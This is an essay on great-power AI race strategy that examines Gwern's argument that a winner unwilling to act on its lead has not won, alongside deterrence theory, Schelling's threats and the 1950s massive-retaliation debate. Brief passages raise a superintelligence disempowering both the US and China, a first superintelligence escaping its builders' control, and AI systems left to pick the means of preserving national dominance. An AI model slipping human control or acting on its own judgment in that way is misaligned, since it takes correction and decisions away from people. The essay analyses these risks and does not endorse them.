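# Would the winner of an AI race act on its victory? Executable and merely stated strategies in great-power competition

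## What states mean by winning an AI race

An AI race is a competition between states to build the most capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The phrase nearly always refers to the United States and China. Many people who favour racing assume that the first country to build a sufficiently advanced system could then secure its position permanently, and they accept considerable expense and danger for that reason. In November 2024 the essayist Gwern Branwen questioned this assumption by asking what the winner would do next. He argued that a plan nobody would order carried out is not a real plan. If he is right, a country could win the race and end up worse off than before the race began. The dispute is more about strategy than computing, and much of it concerns the old question of what powerful states will do with superiority once they have it.

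### The technology at the finish line

Writers on the subject use several overlapping names for what the racers are trying to build. "Transformative AI" means any AI that changes the world's economy and military balance on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever kind of system it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is far above that level, and the paper suggests it may be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. AI could be transformative without being AGI. For example, a system that designed weapons and ran factories superbly, but did little else, might overturn the military balance. An AGI might also transform very little if it cost too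 much to run.

Opinions in late 2026 differ on how close AGI is. Rendall and colleagues note that many now expect it within a decade and that a few maintain it has already arrived. They add that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in engineering new AI systems. Zilan Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones.

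People who think a lead of a few months could decide an AI race usually have a feedback loop in mind. AI systems can help design better AI systems, which then help even more with the next round, and the same loop can extend to the design and manufacture of chips. Researchers call a runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion. Software is also easy to copy, so a state with one AGI could soon have an enormous workforce of them. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, think AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if developers keep scaling it up without a collective agreement to slow down. At that rate, a rival one year behind would be behind by ten years of ordinary progress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", and the strongest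 argument for racing is that a short head start could grow into one.

This chain has weak links. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who point out that even a brilliant idea must get through procurement and production before it changes anything. Other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The country in second place may also have nuclear weapons, which a lead in software does not remove by itself.

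### What American officials have said

The best-known official call for a race is the first of the 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November. It proposed that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission is an advisory body, and all 12 of its members voted to approve the report. It specifically recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that it direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top grade in the system that moves defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. Both steps concern how fast the country gets to AGI, not what it would do after acquiring it.

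The Commission did not even make clear what would count as reaching AGI. It described AGI as matching or exceeding human capabilities in all cognitive domains, but said in the same sentence that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Those are different thresholds, possibly years apart. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article published the same day in the newsletter Obsolete, made part of this point. It also found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page document, all in the passages on racing to build it, and no evidence there for commissioner Jacob Helberg's claim to Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". (Whether China is racing remains in dispute.) Helberg also made a historical argument to Reuters, that countries that are first to exploit a burst of technological change can often shift the global balance of power, which is much less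 than a permanent victory.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the slogan, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because officials believed that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but changed what winning meant. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", yet several of the president's advisers doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then its "AI czar", took winning to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". In this sense a country wins by selling chips, software and standards to everyone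 else, which requires neither a sudden breakthrough nor threats against other countries.

The language of 2026 has been more martial but no more precise. In June the White House spoke of ensuring that the country "continues to dominate globally" (*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The same month, it wrote that agreements with eight AI companies for work on the military's classified networks had made the American armed forces "the premier AI-enabled fighting force" (*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026).

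On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He also said that winning would help to address the technology's risks, but that would depend on what the winner did next.

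Since 29 September, "Super Intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI of every kind, including systems that sort mail. That day Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must now use the new term in official communications wherever the law permits, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country in the lead, as iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence",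 a remark that A News quoted in *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He was using his own name for the whole technology, not announcing a machine far cleverer than people.

Xi Jinping has avoided this vocabulary in public. In a July speech in Shanghai, he said that AI development should not be one country's solo performance (quoted in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, The Daily Jagran, 2026).

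President Trump was still talking about the AI race in December. On the 4th he was due at a chip factory in Phoenix, and the Associated Press report *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*, published by WPXI, described him as intent on staying ahead of China in a race for AI dominance. Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding, reported his remarks to journalists that day in *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). It paraphrased him as saying that victory will go to whoever first achieves superiority in AI. If the paraphrase is fair, the statement is nearly circular, since it defines the winner as whoever gets ahead.

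### The vocabulary of threats

To turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage, a state would at some point have to influence a rival that does not want to lose. The terms for this kind of influence come mostly from Cold War nuclear strategy.

Deterrence means threatening someone to stop them from acting. The United States practised it when it told the Soviet Union that an attack on West Germany would mean war with America. Compellence means threatening someone to make them act, or undo what they have already done. In October 1962 President Kennedy blockaded Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles it had placed there. In an AI race, a leader who tells a rival to shut down its laboratories is practising compellence, while one who warns the rival against attacking American data centres is practising deterrence.

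Either kind of threat works only if it is credible, meaning that the target thinks it is likely enough to be carried out that the target changes its behavior. Having the means to carry out a threat is not enough to make it credible. A nuclear power has the means to use its arsenal over a fishing dispute, but if it threatened to do so, the fishermen would keep fishing because they would not believe the threat.

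Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first strike. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine hidden at sea at all times so that it could still retaliate if an enemy destroyed every base on British soil. When two enemies both have this ability on a large enough scale, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction. By the late 1960s, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could launch a nuclear attack on the other without expecting to lose its own cities.

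A state might try to escape that situation with a counterforce strike, which is meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them, for instance by hitting missile silos and bomber bases without warning. A state launches a preventive attack, by contrast, because it expects its rival to be too strong later, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor.

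These terms show that an advantage can be very large without being "decisive" in Bostrom's sense. A country could have by far the best AI in the world, with the stronger economy and army that came with it, and still be unable to dictate to a rival whose submarines it could not find.

### Being first and being finished

Some races end when one side wins. The United States landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, and because the prize was to be first, no later landing could take it away. Competition over the atomic bomb continued after the first success. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, and the most dangerous decades of the competition followed. Obsolete relayed a remark from social media that it was telling that the Commission had not asked for an "Apollo Project". The Commission's choice of the bomb project as its model was probably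 more accurate than its drafters intended. AGI resembles the bomb in that a second country can build it too, and the first country's success would show the second that it is possible.

The state that comes first gets a period in which it has a capability its rival lacks. That period might last a few months or a few years, and the lead might grow if the feedback loop is as strong as some expect. To end the competition, rather than just reach a capability first, the leader would have to use that time to make the rival unable or unwilling to catch up, or to get it to agree to terms.

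Most official talk of winning refers to a looser goal, staying ahead. That goal has no natural end point, so a country that pursues it must keep renewing its lead and can never say that it has won. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people argue that the United States could slow down once it was further ahead of China. She asked them how far would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She concluded from the policies on offer that the implicit answer was "the larger the lead, the better."

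A decisive strategic advantage would in a sense end the race, but it is defined only as a lead that would allow a state to dominate its rivals. Somebody would still have to give the order to use it, whether by sabotaging another country's laboratories, issuing an ultimatum to a nuclear power or bombing its data centres. Advocates of racing need what may be called an exit plan, an account of how the leading state would use its lead to end the competition in its favour before rivals catch up. A few have offered one, including Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, both in 2024. An exit plan can be a stated strategy, which people announce or take for granted whether or not anyone would carry it out. It can also be an executable strategy, which may be worded identically but which the people with authority to order it would in fact order when the moment came.

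In a comment on the Obsolete article, Gwern asked, "What does winning look like? What do you do next?" He imagined a country that had AGI a year, or at most two, before China, with millions of copies of the system ready for instructions. A further question is whether anyone would order that next step.

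## The argument that a winner who will not act has not won

Gwern posted his comment on the forum LessWrong, and Obsolete then reprinted it in full below its own article. In a longer version on his website, *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern challenges supporters of racing to state their long-term exit plan. He summarizes their apparent plan in four steps: (1) a country races to AGI and wins, (2) other countries start racing for their own, (3) "???", and (4) "profit!"

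In the website version, Gwern adds that supporters must explain why they think their plan will actually happen, when governments so often settle for an easier stopgap. Gwern also asks who the "you" is in "what will you do next?", since the analyst who drafts an exit plan probably won't be the person who decides whether to carry it out.

Most of his text consists of questions, but there is an argument behind them with four premises:

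1. A country that races can get AGI a year before its main rival, or two years at the most.
2. Its success shows other countries that AGI is possible, gives away much of the method, and persuades them to catch up before it is too late.
3. The lead is therefore temporary, unless the leader uses it to stop the others.
4. Every use of the lead that would make it permanent is one that the leader's government would decline to order.

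On this argument, a winner that does not act eventually loses its lead. It has spent resources on the race and now faces rivals that also have AGI, and its victory spurred them to build it.

The first three premises are about technology and how it spreads. The argument is unusual because the fourth is a prediction about politicians.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that Gwern leaves mostly unstated. One is that the winner's gains during its year in front do not outweigh what it loses by racing. He imagines growth of more than 10% that year. In an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, that would mean about $3 trillion of extra output, which the country would keep after China caught up. If the winner still ends up worse off, it must be mainly because it is less secure. The other assumption is that the rival would not have built AGI anyway, or at least not so soon.

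### How long the lead would last

Gwern based his view of China on the physicist Steve Hsu's account of his meetings with investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Larks (2024), in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, reposted Gwern's comment, including this opening part. As Gwern understood Hsu, the Chinese government was more worried about chips, Taiwan and demographics, and nobody there would spend a billion dollars on one training run without explicit backing from the top leadership. China would instead let the Americans go first, then copy the results and sell them more cheaply. Gwern had also written in 2024 that it was far from obvious that a real AI arms race with China existed. He was willing to grant that the United States would win because he doubted that China was racing.

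Some readers thought he had misread his source. One of them, 1a3orn, quoted the transcript, in which Hsu spoke of national plans to build data centres and the chips to run them. Garrison Lovely, who wrote the Obsolete article, passed on Hsu's clarification that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier of AI, including AGI and superintelligence.

This correction supports Gwern's third premise, because if China is already near the frontier, an American lead is likely to be shorter than the year or two he allowed. But it also weakens another part of his argument, because a country that is already trying to build AGI does not need an American victory to prompt it. The winner would still face a rival with AGI, but it would have faced one anyway, so by racing it would have lost only the resources it spent and perhaps some goodwill.

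In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for Lawfare, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) offer the best evidence that victory would help rivals catch up. They argue that AI knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked, but competitors could see that the approach succeeded and put their effort into it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

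They also describe distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

AGI may not spread as fast as o1 did. A rival could know exactly how to build it and still need years to assemble the data centres. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technical leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and manufacturing skill that is hard to write down, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers. However, the most advanced AI runs on chips made with that lithography, so part of a lead in AI may also be slow to copy.

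A winner might also try to keep its success secret, although Gwern assumes that it would show off its AGI publicly. Secrecy would at best delay discovery, however. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judges that American projects probably could not secure themselves well enough to stop China from following their technical progress.

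The more serious challenge to the third premise is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. Whether a head start lasts under this feedback depends on the shape of the growth curve. If capability multiplies by ten every year in both countries and the rival is one year behind, the leader stays ten times ahead indefinitely. If growth slows as the technology matures, a one-year lead matters less and less. If growth keeps accelerating, the leader's advantage increases without limit.

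Arbel and Tokson expect the slower kind of growth. They note that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that each equal improvement in AI has so far required multiplying the computing power. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the bottlenecks. A critic of Gwern on LessWrong expected growth faster than exponential, and thought the leader might therefore always stay far enough ahead. The disagreement remains open because nobody has yet seen such a loop run to its end. But even a constant tenfold lead would leave the rival with its own AGI and whatever weapons it already had.

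### What would have to happen next

If the lead is temporary, the winner has to do something with it. Arbel and Tokson reach the same conclusion as Gwern, though their main aim is to rebut the use of the race as a reason not to regulate AI companies. They too see no finish line in military competition over AI, and argue that a country could win a lasting victory only by permanently disabling its competitor. It could conquer the other country, or destroy its ability ever to do AI research, which would take widespread destruction followed by continual monitoring. It could also threaten annihilation so convincingly that the other country accepted permanent subordination.

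They think it would be a moral abomination to use a superweapon on a peaceful competitor. Gwern's argument holds even if they are wrong, because it depends only on the prediction that the winner would never give the order, whether from conscience, fear of retaliation or ordinary reluctance to be blamed.

Gwern lists more options. The winner could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, stopping short of nuclear war. It could lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and to approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share or license its technology to buy China off, or simply enjoy the economic growth until Chinese AGIs arrived. Governments would find the last two much easier to order than the first two, but China would end up with AGI under either one.

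Gwern argues that the winner cannot solve this problem by asking its new AGIs what to do, because an adviser can only recommend an action and somebody still has to approve it. Many people would suggest asking them, since they would be cleverer than any analyst writing beforehand, but Gwern calls this "an unserious response". Suppose the AGIs study the matter for a week and report that sabotage would work, air strikes might work, and nothing else would keep China from catching up. If the president was unwilling to order sabotage or air strikes before, the report has not given the winner a plan.

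He compares this with the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to attack the Soviet Union while the United States still had an atomic monopoly. Gwern thinks the plan was viable in theory but was never going to happen. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, an earlier forum post, retells the episode as if it lay seventy years in the future. A country called Nacirema ("American" backwards) has a terrible new technology, and a famous genius urges it to make its rival accept inspections or be destroyed. Nacirema has several years to decide but does nothing, partly because no politician or company would gain from the ultimatum.

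Readers of the parable disagreed about whether that was a mistake. One argued that the ultimatum would have required permanent inspectors in research institutes everywhere and the will to destroy any country that resisted. Another replied that monitoring uranium ore and a few specialised goods would have been enough. Who was right doesn't matter for the fourth premise, because the plan goes unexecuted whether a government wisely rejects it or is too sluggish to adopt it.

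However, Gwern's dismissal of the AGIs' advice holds only if every workable plan they could find is one the winner is already unwilling to carry out. A superintelligence might find something new, or make an old option so much safer that a president who had refused it would now agree. Arbel and Tokson allow that a superintelligence could provide "insights, solutions, and capabilities beyond human ability to conceive or counter". That is a reason to hope for an exit plan, but it does not supply one. Anyone who supports a race on this basis is betting that an easy and acceptable solution exists.

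A president who would never order an attack on Chinese laboratories might still sign a vague instruction telling American AI systems to "preserve American leadership", and leave the details to them. A human would still have to decide to delegate, but that decision might be much easier than ordering the attack. Gwern does not discuss this possibility.

### The button

In the discussion under Gwern's comment, one critic denied that officials would hesitate. The critic, who was not a China hawk, guessed that the hawks were assuming something like a swarm of tiny robots that melts every GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI. (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized this example.) With such a weapon, AGI would let the free countries disarm China without millions of deaths.

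The reply was that even this would be hard to order. In practice, a particular president would have to authorise an overt act of war against a nuclear power, a step that a thought experiment can leave out. China would suffer a humiliating loss of sovereignty, which no major power would accept quietly, and the loss would discredit overnight a century of Communist Party claims to national revival. The reply invited Americans to imagine China doing the same to them. It added that if such weapons seemed likely, governments would announce in advance that they would treat their use as equivalent to an invasion or a nuclear strike.

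The critic then described a better weapon, a button that would destroy all of China's long-range weapons along with its large computing clusters. Officials would press it without hesitation, the critic argued, and China would be unable to retaliate. The critic compared this with Iran's supposed failure in late 2024 to respond to Israel's campaign against Iran's allies Hamas and Hezbollah. This was a poor example, because Iran had fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel that October.

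The next reply was that the strategy had changed. At first the robots melted chips, but once somebody mentioned retaliation, they also destroyed missiles. According to the same reply, the new version might have further problems. One is that a country can replace the weapons it has lost, so the winner would have to strike again later or station people in China to prevent rearmament.

The amendments meant to fix faults in the plan made the act itself larger. An attack on data centres became an attempt to disarm a nuclear power in a single strike, probably followed by an occupation or a permanent inspection regime. Each addition made retaliation less likely if the whole plan worked, but also gave a president more reason to doubt that it would work.

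The critic also asked whether the claim was that a year's lead would be too short to build such a button or that nobody would press it, a good question that the reply did not answer directly. Gwern's argument can hold either way, because it requires only that, for each possible exit, the winner could not prepare it in time or would not order it once it was ready. A president might well press a button that was perfectly reliable, bloodless and permanent. The fourth premise is much more plausible for the weapons a government could expect to have after a year, which its generals would have had little chance to test on a real opponent.

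Both sides also mentioned Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme. The critic cited it as evidence of a willingness to act boldly, while the reply cited it as evidence that bold sabotage may not settle anything.

### Whether the plan could be secret

The critic also defended the hawks by pointing out that governments do not publish their war plans, so from outside a state with a secret plan looks the same as a state with none. Surprise and ambiguity have military value. If the United States announced how it would attack Chinese data centres, China could bury or move them.

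The reply argued that people who publicly call for a race should not be advertising it if secrecy is essential. It mentioned that at least five Chinese translations of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, a prominent American case for racing, were said to be in circulation. If they do need public support, they should make a convincing public case that includes how the race ends. Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a private letter, delivered by a trusted adviser, rather than writing a vague newspaper article about how scientific advances might lead to new weapons. The critic strongly agreed and conceded that people should be having the conversation in private instead.

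That concession does not settle the matter, because the choice is less stark than either of them made it. The United States publishes its general policy on when it might use nuclear weapons but keeps its target lists secret. Advocates of an AI race could likewise say whether they intend to buy China off, outgrow it, sabotage it or threaten it, without describing any piece of malware. Openness would help some exit plans. A promise to share the benefits of AGI, for example, might weaken a rival's motive to race, but only if the rival hears and believes it.

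Arbel and Tokson argue that if policymakers are steering Americans towards a war of domination, they owe the public an open debate about it instead of euphemisms such as "speed wins". They suspect that policymakers may not have thought that far ahead. The existence of a secret plan would refute that suspicion, but it would not answer Gwern's fourth premise. Somebody would still have to order the plan carried out, and outsiders cannot judge whether anyone would without knowing roughly what the plan is.

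Gwern calls the public proposals "not even wrong", a phrase from physics for claims too vague to test. That seems fair to the proposals that stop at acquiring AGI, but it is too harsh on the few advocates who have described what should happen afterwards, whatever the merits of their plans.

### What an option is worth if nobody takes it

An invented example with arbitrary numbers shows how much difference the fourth premise can make. A country is certain to win an AI race if it enters. Racing subtracts 20 units from the value of its outcome, and staying out has a value of zero. After winning, the country can disarm its rival, share the technology or do nothing.

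| What the winner does | Value if it does this | Probability that it does | Value × probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disarms the rival | 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Shares the technology | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Does nothing | 5 | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 8.4 |

Someone who assumes that the winner will take its best option calculates 100 − 20 = 80 and concludes that the country should race. This is the stated value of winning. The executed value weights each option's value by the probability that the government would choose it, which gives 8.4 − 20 = −11.6. The country has the same technology and options in both calculations, which differ only in what they assume its leaders will do.

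The result is sensitive to the 0.02 probability of disarming the rival. If that probability rises and the other two shrink in proportion, racing breaks even at about 14%. With these numbers, a supporter of racing therefore has to show only about a one-in-seven chance that the government would act, not that it probably would.

But the value of 100 applies only if disarmament succeeds. If it works six times in ten, and failure means a war worth −200, the average value of trying is (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 200) = −20, which is worse than doing nothing. A more resolute president would then make racing less worthwhile, and the reluctance that the fourth premise predicts would be good judgement. Leaders often decline an option because they have noticed the harm it might do, which is one reason not to treat willingness as a separate obstacle that firm leadership could remove.

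The comparison also depends on valuing staying out at zero. If the rival would then win the race and use its victory ruthlessly, staying out might be worth −50, and racing at −11.6 would be the better choice. But Gwern's question about the winner's next move applies to the rival too, so the −50 would have to be justified by explaining what the rival would do after winning.

### Two ways to lose by winning

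People sometimes say that "you lose even if you win" an AI race, which conflates two claims. One is Gwern's, that the winner will not use its advantage and so will end up facing armed rivals. The other is that winning is itself a disaster, for example because the country that builds the first superintelligence loses control of it.

*The Hopium Wars*, an essay against the idea that democracies should race ahead of China, makes the second kind of case. It calls the contest a "suicide race", arguing that a Western push would almost certainly lead China to race too and both sides to cut corners on safety. Arbel and Tokson make both claims in one article, arguing that there is no finish line and that it would be extraordinarily reckless to deploy a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it reliably with human interests.

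IAPS distinguishes two outcomes in its account of how China might see an American superintelligence. In one, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage over China. In the other, the superintelligence disempowers both countries. The analysis treats the second as no better for China than the first, so China has reason to fear American success either way, but the two outcomes are very different for the United States.

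The claims also require different evidence. Testing Gwern's means looking at what governments have done with past superiority and what an AI leader could realistically order, while testing the other means studying whether developers can control very capable systems. Either claim could be true without the other. A perfectly obedient AGI would not make a president any more willing to attack China, and a president eager to attack might still have an AGI that ignored instructions.

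The two problems are connected in one way. The vague instruction to "preserve American leadership" would get around the first, the president's reluctance, by letting AI systems choose the means. A country that used it would therefore be relying heavily on having solved the second.

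## When a threat deters and when it does not

A winner might hope to stop its rival by threatening to attack instead of attacking. If the rival believed the threat and stopped work on AGI, nobody would have to give the order to attack, which Gwern expects a president would refuse to give. Economists and nuclear strategists studied when such threats succeed for much of the 1950s and 1960s, and some of their answers are fairly exact.

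### A threat worked out backwards

Suppose the leading state tells a challenger to stop building AGI and threatens to destroy its data centres if it continues. The challenger moves first and either proceeds or holds back. If it proceeds, the leading state either attacks, starting a war that both would regret, or backs down. The numbers are invented and measure each side's gain or loss relative to the challenger holding back.

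| Challenger | Threatener | Result for the challenger | Result for the threatener |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Holds back | (no move) | 0 | 0 |
| Proceeds | Gives way | +10 | −20 |
| Proceeds | Punishes | −90 | −100 |

Solving a game like this starts with the last move. Once the challenger has proceeded, the threatener loses 100 if it carries out the threat and 20 if it gives way, so it gives way. The challenger can work this out in advance, so it proceeds and gains 10 rather than nothing. The threat fails to deter, even though the threatener could have carried it out and the punishment would have hurt the challenger badly.

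There seems to be another solution, in which the challenger holds back because it is convinced that the threatener will punish. The threatener then loses nothing by planning to punish, so neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. This meets game theory's usual test of a stable outcome, the Nash equilibrium. In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be the best one available from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never expect to reach. The plan to punish fails this test because the threatener would abandon it once the challenger acted.

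An executable strategy, in Gwern's sense, is close to a subgame-perfect one, but Selten's players always do whatever benefits them most. A real president might refuse, out of conscience or fear of blame, to give an advantageous order, so a plan can be subgame-perfect without being executable.

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) similarly defined a threat as a statement that one will do something one would clearly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. If the speaker would want to act anyway, Schelling called the statement a warning. If the threatener would lose 150 instead of 20 by giving way, the same words about data centres would be a warning, and the challenger ought to believe them. In a passage that Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* reprints, Schelling tentatively drew the line at the national border. A state hardly needs to argue that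 it would defend its own territory, but it has to make its threats about anywhere else believable.

This reasoning is easy to apply in the wrong order. In a LessWrong discussion of Schelling's book, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, one commenter asked why the United States did not announce at the end of the Second World War that it would use nuclear weapons on any country that tried to develop them. Another asked what the president should do on learning two years later that Britain had a well-advanced bomb project: "Do you nuke London?" The first commenter would have tried secret diplomacy, then called on the British to vote out their government, and finally destroyed a published list of sites, one a day, but expected "some backward induction" to persuade Britain never to start. Backward induction starts with the last move, which here is the president's decision about whether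 to bomb London. If British officials thought that no president would order the attack, they could safely go ahead with the project.

### How likely punishment has to be

Few challengers can be certain what the other side will do. Let *p* be the challenger's estimate of the probability that the threatener will punish it. The challenger gains *g* if it proceeds and escapes punishment, loses *L* if it proceeds and is punished, and loses *s* if it holds back. Proceeding is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average, and holding back is worth −*s*. So threats deter the challenger only if

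*p* ≥ (*g* + *s*) / (*g* + *L*).

Schelling derived the same ratio. He mostly worked with a simpler case, in which holding back brings no loss and the gain from proceeding is 1, so the threshold is 1/(1 + *L*).

| Gain from proceeding unpunished (*g*) | Loss from holding back (*s*) | Loss if punished (*L*) | Lowest probability that deters |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.20 |
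| 10 | 50 | 90 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 50 | 590 | 0.10 |

A challenger that would lose nothing by holding back is deterred by a one-in-ten chance of punishment. If it would lose 50 by holding back, the same punishment has to be 60% likely. At 90, holding back is as bad as being punished, so only certain punishment deters it, and beyond 90 no threat of this size works. A government that thinks it will end up permanently at another country's mercy if it stops building AGI is near the high end of this scale. It may proceed even if it fully understands the threat and believes it is serious.

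The threatener can respond by threatening something worse, but it would have to raise the punishment from 90 to 590 to bring the threshold back from 0.60 to 0.10. A much larger war would usually be worse for the threatener too, so the challenger would have more reason to think the threatener was bluffing. The alternative is to make holding back less painful. If the leader could cut the rival's loss from 50 to 10, for example by sharing the benefits of AGI or guaranteeing the rival's security, the threshold would fall to 0.20 with no change in the punishment. But the leader could break its promise once the rival had stopped, so the promise must be credible as well.

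Daniel Ellsberg, then a strategist at the RAND Corporation, applied similar reasoning to the Soviet Union in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He pointed out that Soviet leaders would compare a nuclear attack with their best alternative, so deterrence could weaken if peace became worse for them. He mentioned losses in a limited war, failing alliances and uprisings at home as possible causes. Albert Wohlstetter had likewise argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence was precarious and had stringent requirements.

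Ellsberg also calculated a different threshold, which he called the critical risk: the probability of being attacked above which a state would rather attack first. Suppose peace is worth 0 to a state, waiting and being struck is worth −100, striking an opponent that was not about to strike is worth −50, and striking when the opponent does too is worth −80. The state will wait unless it thinks an attack is more than about 71% likely. If peace is worth −40 instead, the threshold drops to about 33%. A rival that fares badly under the leader's terms is therefore harder to deter and quicker to act on a false alarm.

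### Massive retaliation and its critics

In the 1950s, the United States tested how well a threat it would be reluctant to carry out could deter. On 12 January 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the country would rely mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate instantly by means and at places of our choosing" (quoted in TIME, *The New Focus*, 1954). The policy became known as massive retaliation.

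Dulles threatened the Soviet Union itself because that was cheaper than keeping American armies permanently in Korea, Europe and elsewhere. President Eisenhower was convinced that the Soviet Union was trying to bankrupt the United States by stirring up local wars against its allies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Massive Retaliation*. Dulles never directly mentioned nuclear weapons in the speech, but his audience understood that he meant them.

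Within weeks, officials were giving conflicting accounts of what he had meant. Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), a critique from that March, remarked that Admiral Radford and his colleagues had tried to explain the doctrine but ended up explaining it away, and that Eisenhower denied it was new while Dulles maintained that it was. Dulles then told reporters that he had never said the United States would retaliate instantly. TIME's *Emphasis on Capacity* quoted him as saying that the essential thing was "to have the capacity to retaliate instantly". He had retreated to claiming that the country could retaliate instantly, which few people had doubted.

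William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, published the most influential critique that November. He argued that an enemy would consider American intentions as well as capabilities, and would judge those intentions by recent conduct. The United States had fought for three years in Korea without using atomic weapons, and in the spring of 1954 it had stayed out of the war in Indochina. The Soviet Union could now strike back with atomic weapons. If it defied an American threat over some small country, Washington would have to choose between atomic war and a humiliating retreat. Kaufmann wanted the United States to have forces that could fight a local war, so that its threats would be in proportion to what it was trying to prevent.

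Henry Kissinger, then an academic, argued in *Force and Diplomacy in Nuclear Age* (2022), a reposted essay from the 1950s, that it made all the difference which side had to start a thermonuclear war. He wrote that the Soviets could create situations that the Americans could escape only by starting one.

*Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on strategy, explains that a challenger can also advance in steps that are each too small to trigger the threatened response. Strategists call this "salami tactics". If the challenger in the two-move game divides its project into ten equal steps, the threatener would have to accept a loss of 100 at each step to avoid a loss of 2. This helps the challenger because the threatener is usually much less than a tenth as willing to fight over one step as over the whole project. If each step carried a tenth of the original risk, dividing the project would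 not help. A country also builds AGI in steps, adding data centres, chips and training runs one at a time, and none of them is an obvious reason to start a war.

Under President Kennedy, the United States turned to what it called flexible response, a range of military options between doing nothing and all-out nuclear war. In the summer of 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev renewed his ultimatum demanding an end to Western rights in West Berlin, and Kennedy answered with a large build-up of conventional forces in Europe. American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Massive retaliation questioned* calls this the first practical test of the new approach. The build-up also brought back the expense Dulles had wanted to avoid. Flexible response included battlefield nuclear weapons as well as conventional forces. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, notes that academic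 theorists never accepted Kissinger's theory of limited nuclear war, yet it became integral to NATO's plans for defending Europe.

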